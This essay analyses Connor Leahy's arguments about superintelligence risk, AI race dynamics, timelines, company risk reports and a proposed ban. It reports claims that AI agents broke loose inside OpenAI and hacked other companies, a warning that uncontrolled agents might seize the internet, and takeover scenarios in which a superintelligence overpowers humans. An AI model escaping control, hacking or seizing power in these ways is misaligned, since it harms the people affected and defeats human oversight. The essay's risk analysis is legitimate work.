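Equals usually trade rather than fight, because each has only a modest chance of winning and would lose a lot in the fight. A superintelligence would be almost sure to beat humans while losing little, so it would have no need to trade unless people had something it could not take.

The objection is stronger if there are many AIs with different aims. They would need property rules to avoid fighting one another, and an AI that robbed humans might show the rest that it could not be trusted. Leahy accepts that there could be billions of superintelligences, but expects them to fight or do business among themselves while humans are shut out. He does not explain why their rules would exclude us, but there are precedents. In the nineteenth century, European empires largely respected one another's claims in Africa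 while taking land from the people who lived there.

### Would there be warnings?

Greenberg also suggested that smaller disasters would come first and prompt people to act. Leahy objected to hoping for deaths and asked what signal people were waiting for. He said that experts had warned of a pandemic for 20 years, and governments still reacted late to COVID. In AI, he said, people kept raising the bar for what would count as the real thing. He argued that you can only react too early or too late to exponential growth.

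Events in 2026 support both of them. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, but OpenAI did not begin to disclose this until the end of July. The public therefore did not hear about this warning for some weeks.

The US government, however, moved very fast in another case. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around their safeguards. The order came three days after launch, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. So a government can get a model shut off, at least if the model runs on one company's servers and does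 not resist.

Leahy approved of the government having this power, but told Everlast that it would not be enough, because taking a superintelligence off the market would not help if it were still running on a private server. His reply is weaker if several harmful but stoppable systems appear before one that is too strong to stop. Which happens first depends largely on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

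### Leahy's timing

In 2023, Leahy warned that once there were unaligned agents above some threshold of power, everyone would be dead "within six months" or so, and in any case within a few years. Leahy did not say where the threshold was, so the prediction has no start date and is hard to test.

Leahy also made a dated forecast, expecting one of three things to happen "in the next couple of years": agents would become so powerful so fast that everyone died, development would slow down or governments would take control of it, or laboratories would build systems that were safe if people followed the manual. By mid-2025, neither of the first two had happened. The third is arguable, since many people were using AI systems productively, but without the strong guarantees Leahy had in mind. Leahy was much more accurate about the pace of progress, predicting that each two-year period would bring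 at least as much as the one before.

The Everlast interview's title quotes Leahy as announcing that we have 18 months left, but Leahy was less certain in the interview itself. Asked about the point of no return, Leahy said that it would probably be fast recursive self-improvement, and that this was "quite possible within the next 18 months". If self-improvement turned out to be slow, Leahy said, "then it's not over yet". After first suggesting higher figures, Leahy gave perhaps a 10% chance that it was already too late, even if all development stopped that day.

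The listing dates the interview to October 2025, which would mean the 18 months run out in April 2027. The listing must be wrong, because Leahy discusses the June 2026 recall. The interview also refers to a remark by the head of the National Security Agency as news from a few days earlier, and Tom's Hardware traces that remark to a report of 14 June 2026. The 18 months therefore run out around the end of 2027.

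Others now give similar dates. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate that on the current path there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. That estimate is more precise than Leahy's "quite possible" and concerns an event that people could check. If 2028 arrives without a point of no return, Leahy can fairly say the claim was only that it was possible.

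## Why Leahy expects companies and states to keep racing

Several of the people who run AI companies share some of Leahy's fears but keep building, which he attributes to competition. In November 2024, Gus Docker, host of the Future of Life Institute podcast, said developers reason that others will build AGI anyway, and less safely, so they should build it first. Leahy agreed that this was their main argument and called those who make it "the exact people that are going to kill us".

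Leahy thinks racing may be the rational choice for each developer, given the incentives, and does not think most developers are wicked. If one refuses to race, another who cares less about the danger takes its place. The same happens among staff, since anyone worried enough to oppose building AGI would leave OpenAI or Anthropic. Leahy therefore gives no weight to reassurance from the people who remain, just as he would ignore an oil executive who doubted climate change.

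Suppose five founders put the chance of disaster at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, an average of 35%. If the two most worried founders quit, the average among the rest is about 12%, though nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect is a good reason to discount the confidence of people inside the companies, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Selection also affects campaigners, because someone who thought the risk was 2% would be unlikely to work for ControlAI.

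### The race as a game

Imagine two developers, A and B, who can each race or hold back. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores higher by racing, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people often describe the AI race as one.

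Leahy says the description is wrong, because AGI built in a race would kill everyone, including the winner. On that view, every outcome in which somebody races is worth 0 to both:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A races | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Now A never gains by racing. If B holds back, A loses 3 points by racing, and if B races, A dies either way. Leahy similarly said that if China races and America joins in, "we just die marginally faster".

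But this depends on both developers being certain. Let *d* be the chance that the race ends in everyone's death, worth 0; otherwise the payoffs in the first table apply. If B holds back, A gets 4(1 − *d*) by racing and 3 by holding back, so racing is better only when *d* is below 25%. If B races, A gets 2(1 − *d*) by racing and 1 − *d* by holding back, so racing is better unless death is certain. Between 25% and 100%, each developer does best by copying the other. Two frightened developers could therefore keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop, and both could stop if each were sure the other would.

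This calculation assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the extra haste raised *d* from 50% to 80%, A would get 0.4 by joining the race and 0.5 by staying out. Leahy expects a rush to leave no time for safety, which would make holding back more attractive even if a rival kept racing.

The two developers may also disagree about the danger. If B puts the risk at 10%, B's expected payoff from racing against a rival who holds back is 3.6, so B races. A, who is sure that AGI is fatal, expects to die whether A races or holds back. To survive, A has to change B's mind or find someone who can stop B, and most of what Leahy recommends is meant to do one or the other.

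### Who is racing, and what for

Docker suggested that AGI companies differ from oil and tobacco companies because they want to create a better world as well as make money. Leahy agreed, saying that before the current hype, a hard-nosed Wall Street analyst could not have made sense of the race. They divided the people in it into five overlapping groups:

- Utopists believe they must build AGI themselves because they can be trusted to use it well. Leahy puts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI here.
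- Big Tech companies want power and now supply most of the resources. At the time, Amazon was backing Anthropic, Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Google owned DeepMind.
- Accelerationists think technology is good in itself and that opposing it is wrong.
- Zealots, a small group, would welcome AI replacing humanity. Leahy's example is Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, in a story Elon Musk has told, called Musk a speciesist for siding with humans.
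- Opportunists follow money and power, and were in blockchain before this.

Leahy considers the utopists the biggest problem, because a good enough utopia can justify almost anything. Leahy calls Big Tech "more evil" but also more predictable and so easier to regulate, and would prefer to see it in charge if AGI were far off. If this division between groups is right, taxes and liability laws might deter opportunists and large corporations but would do little to stop someone who expects to save the world. Money probably explains more of the race now than it did in 2024, since Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public.

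### The tobacco comparison

Leahy thinks AI companies use the tobacco industry's methods. In his account, a company that profits from the status quo doesn't need to win the argument about harm, because it can stall by calling for more studies, proposing a committee, offering voluntary commitments and warning against acting hastily.

Leahy's main example is a 2023 Senate hearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Leahy recalls Altman replying that this was exactly what he had meant. Altman did not make that false statement, but he was evasive. He talked about jobs without correcting the senator, and said later in the hearing that the technology could go "quite wrong".

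The comparison with tobacco companies is weaker on denial. In 1994, tobacco executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, but Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a public statement in 2023 naming extinction as a risk of AI. Tobacco executives could also avoid the harm by not smoking, whereas nobody at an AI company could escape extinction. The companies may still be stalling, but their leaders must either doubt that the danger is as great as Leahy thinks or believe that somebody else would cause extinction anyway.

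### Are company risk reports marketing?

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". When Democracy Now! asked about this, Leahy said all such ratings were "marketing", with no real scientific evidence or government-approved system behind them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) has since provided an outside check on part of the same report. The reviewers saw a private version of the report and much other internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is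 a plausible cause.

Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, so the public wording was defensible but more reassuring than the evidence. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

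Still, "marketing" doesn't describe everything in the report well. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of these reports, admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it could have kept to itself.

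Leahy has a stronger case about who controls the process. Anthropic sets its own thresholds and decides what reviewers may see. The misalignment rating, the one Leahy was asked about, received a less thorough check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

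Anthropic redacted parts of METR's separate study of the company's research speed, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but it means that competition is now a reason to keep evidence about the race from the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena the company for that evidence.

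### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic made the case for a safety-minded developer in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that some serious dangers may appear only in models close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers without such models would be unable to study the problem. The company's constitution for Claude adds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

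A leading company can also set standards. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. People could measure the acceleration inside a leading company only because one such company opened its records. If Anthropic had closed in 2023, its rivals would probably have carried on without much delay, and the public would know less about what was happening.

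Whether a company's safety work justifies staying in the race depends on how much that work reduces the risk compared with how much the extra competition adds. Suppose that without the company, the chance that someone builds superintelligence too early is 90%, and the chance of disaster if they do is 95%. The total risk is then about 86%. If the company's presence raises the first figure to 95%, its safety work has to lower the second to 90% to break even. Someone who thinks alignment research is making real progress could easily accept that trade-off. Leahy, who thinks the problem is nowhere near solved, sees the company's main effect as extra competition.

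Leahy's reply also offers developers an alternative to racing or quietly leaving. Leahy said in 2024 that, in Amodei's place, they would not build AGI. They would instead go to the president, shouting for help, and explain that one company could not stop the race alone. They would also go to the United Nations and the newspapers, bring in the unions and found a political party.

Something like this happened in September 2026. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, with independent auditors and international rules, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that the pace should be slower (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Amodei also warned that large groups of uncontrolled AI agents might seize the internet as early as March 2027, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development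 amid safety concerns*.

This counts against the simplest version of Leahy's selection argument, under which we would not expect the people still in charge to be alarmed. It also fits the game above, in which frightened developers would stop if they could trust one another. But Amodei's essay proposed only to slow development, and said that even then "progress will still seem fast", whereas Leahy would stop the companies from building superintelligence at all.

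### Making it a crime

Leahy told Democracy Now! that governments should criminalize creating superintelligence, just as building a nuclear bomb is illegal. The law would cover private companies, and governments would also make stopping foreign adversaries from building it a top priority. Of the two factors in the two-factor calculation, such a ban would lower only the chance that someone builds superintelligence too early.

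Leahy thinks lawmakers have to hear the argument before any of this can happen. Leahy called awareness the "number one bottleneck" and said that most people they talked to in Congress did not know about the issue. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, they mentioned a man who got three meetings with his representatives by emailing them a weekly summary of AI news. Leahy wanted two such people in every US state, which would take only 100 volunteers.

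The campaign has an obstacle within the AI safety movement. Leahy said policymakers are baffled when people tell them that AI could kill everyone and then ask them not to ban it. In their summary of *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues claim that the developers racing to build AGI have co-opted many efforts to make AI safe or govern it. Leahy wants supporters and opponents of a ban within the movement to disagree openly, so that lawmakers can tell them apart.

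### Cheating, China and open models

States might sign a ban and cheat. Makers of nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which have few other uses, but the chips that could train a superintelligence also run ordinary AI, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret project. If the project takes four years, they have a 76% chance of catching it in time, but if better methods shorten it to one year, the chance falls to 30%. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce if it also slowed research into more efficient AI.

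Leahy's views on hardware make enforcement look even harder. In 2024 Leahy said that human-level AI might in principle run on a single laptop, and that a very lucky group of hackers could perhaps already build AGI with a few graphics cards and an open model, though it was much more likely to come from a huge training run by a large company. If AGI can be built with so little hardware, a ban enforced at big data centers would buy time, perhaps a lot of it, but could not last forever.

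The most common objection to stopping is that China would go ahead. Docker said he did not want the Chinese government's philosophy to rule the world forever, and Leahy answered that the argument assumes somebody knows how to build a safe AGI. Leahy also criticized Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for arguing at length that AGI is coming and America must win but barely explaining how anyone would align it.

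Leahy thinks racing could start a war, and compared the situation to Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A country that expected its rival to complete a perfect shield would have a reason to strike first, and China might do the same if it thought America was about to use AGI against it. Supporters of a ban argue that China's leaders do not want to die either, and could be persuaded by the same evidence as anyone else. This is a good reply if the evidence is convincing, but Chinese leaders who put the danger at 10% and trust their own engineers could want to survive and still race.

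Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a purely American ban look weak. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap to the frontier is larger because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. Even so, if only American companies stopped, others might catch up within months. An international ban on training could also cover the makers of open models, since they too use large data centers, but no government can recall weights people have already downloaded.

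For now, the US government opposes anything like a ban. According to Reuters, Donald Trump said in early November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His government has heard the warnings and still holds this position, so lack of awareness is evidently no longer the only obstacle. Supporters of a ban can reply that the position is not fixed, since Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September and then announced an AI task force in October. The position would have to move much further, and China would have to agree, before the kind of ban Leahy wants could take effect.
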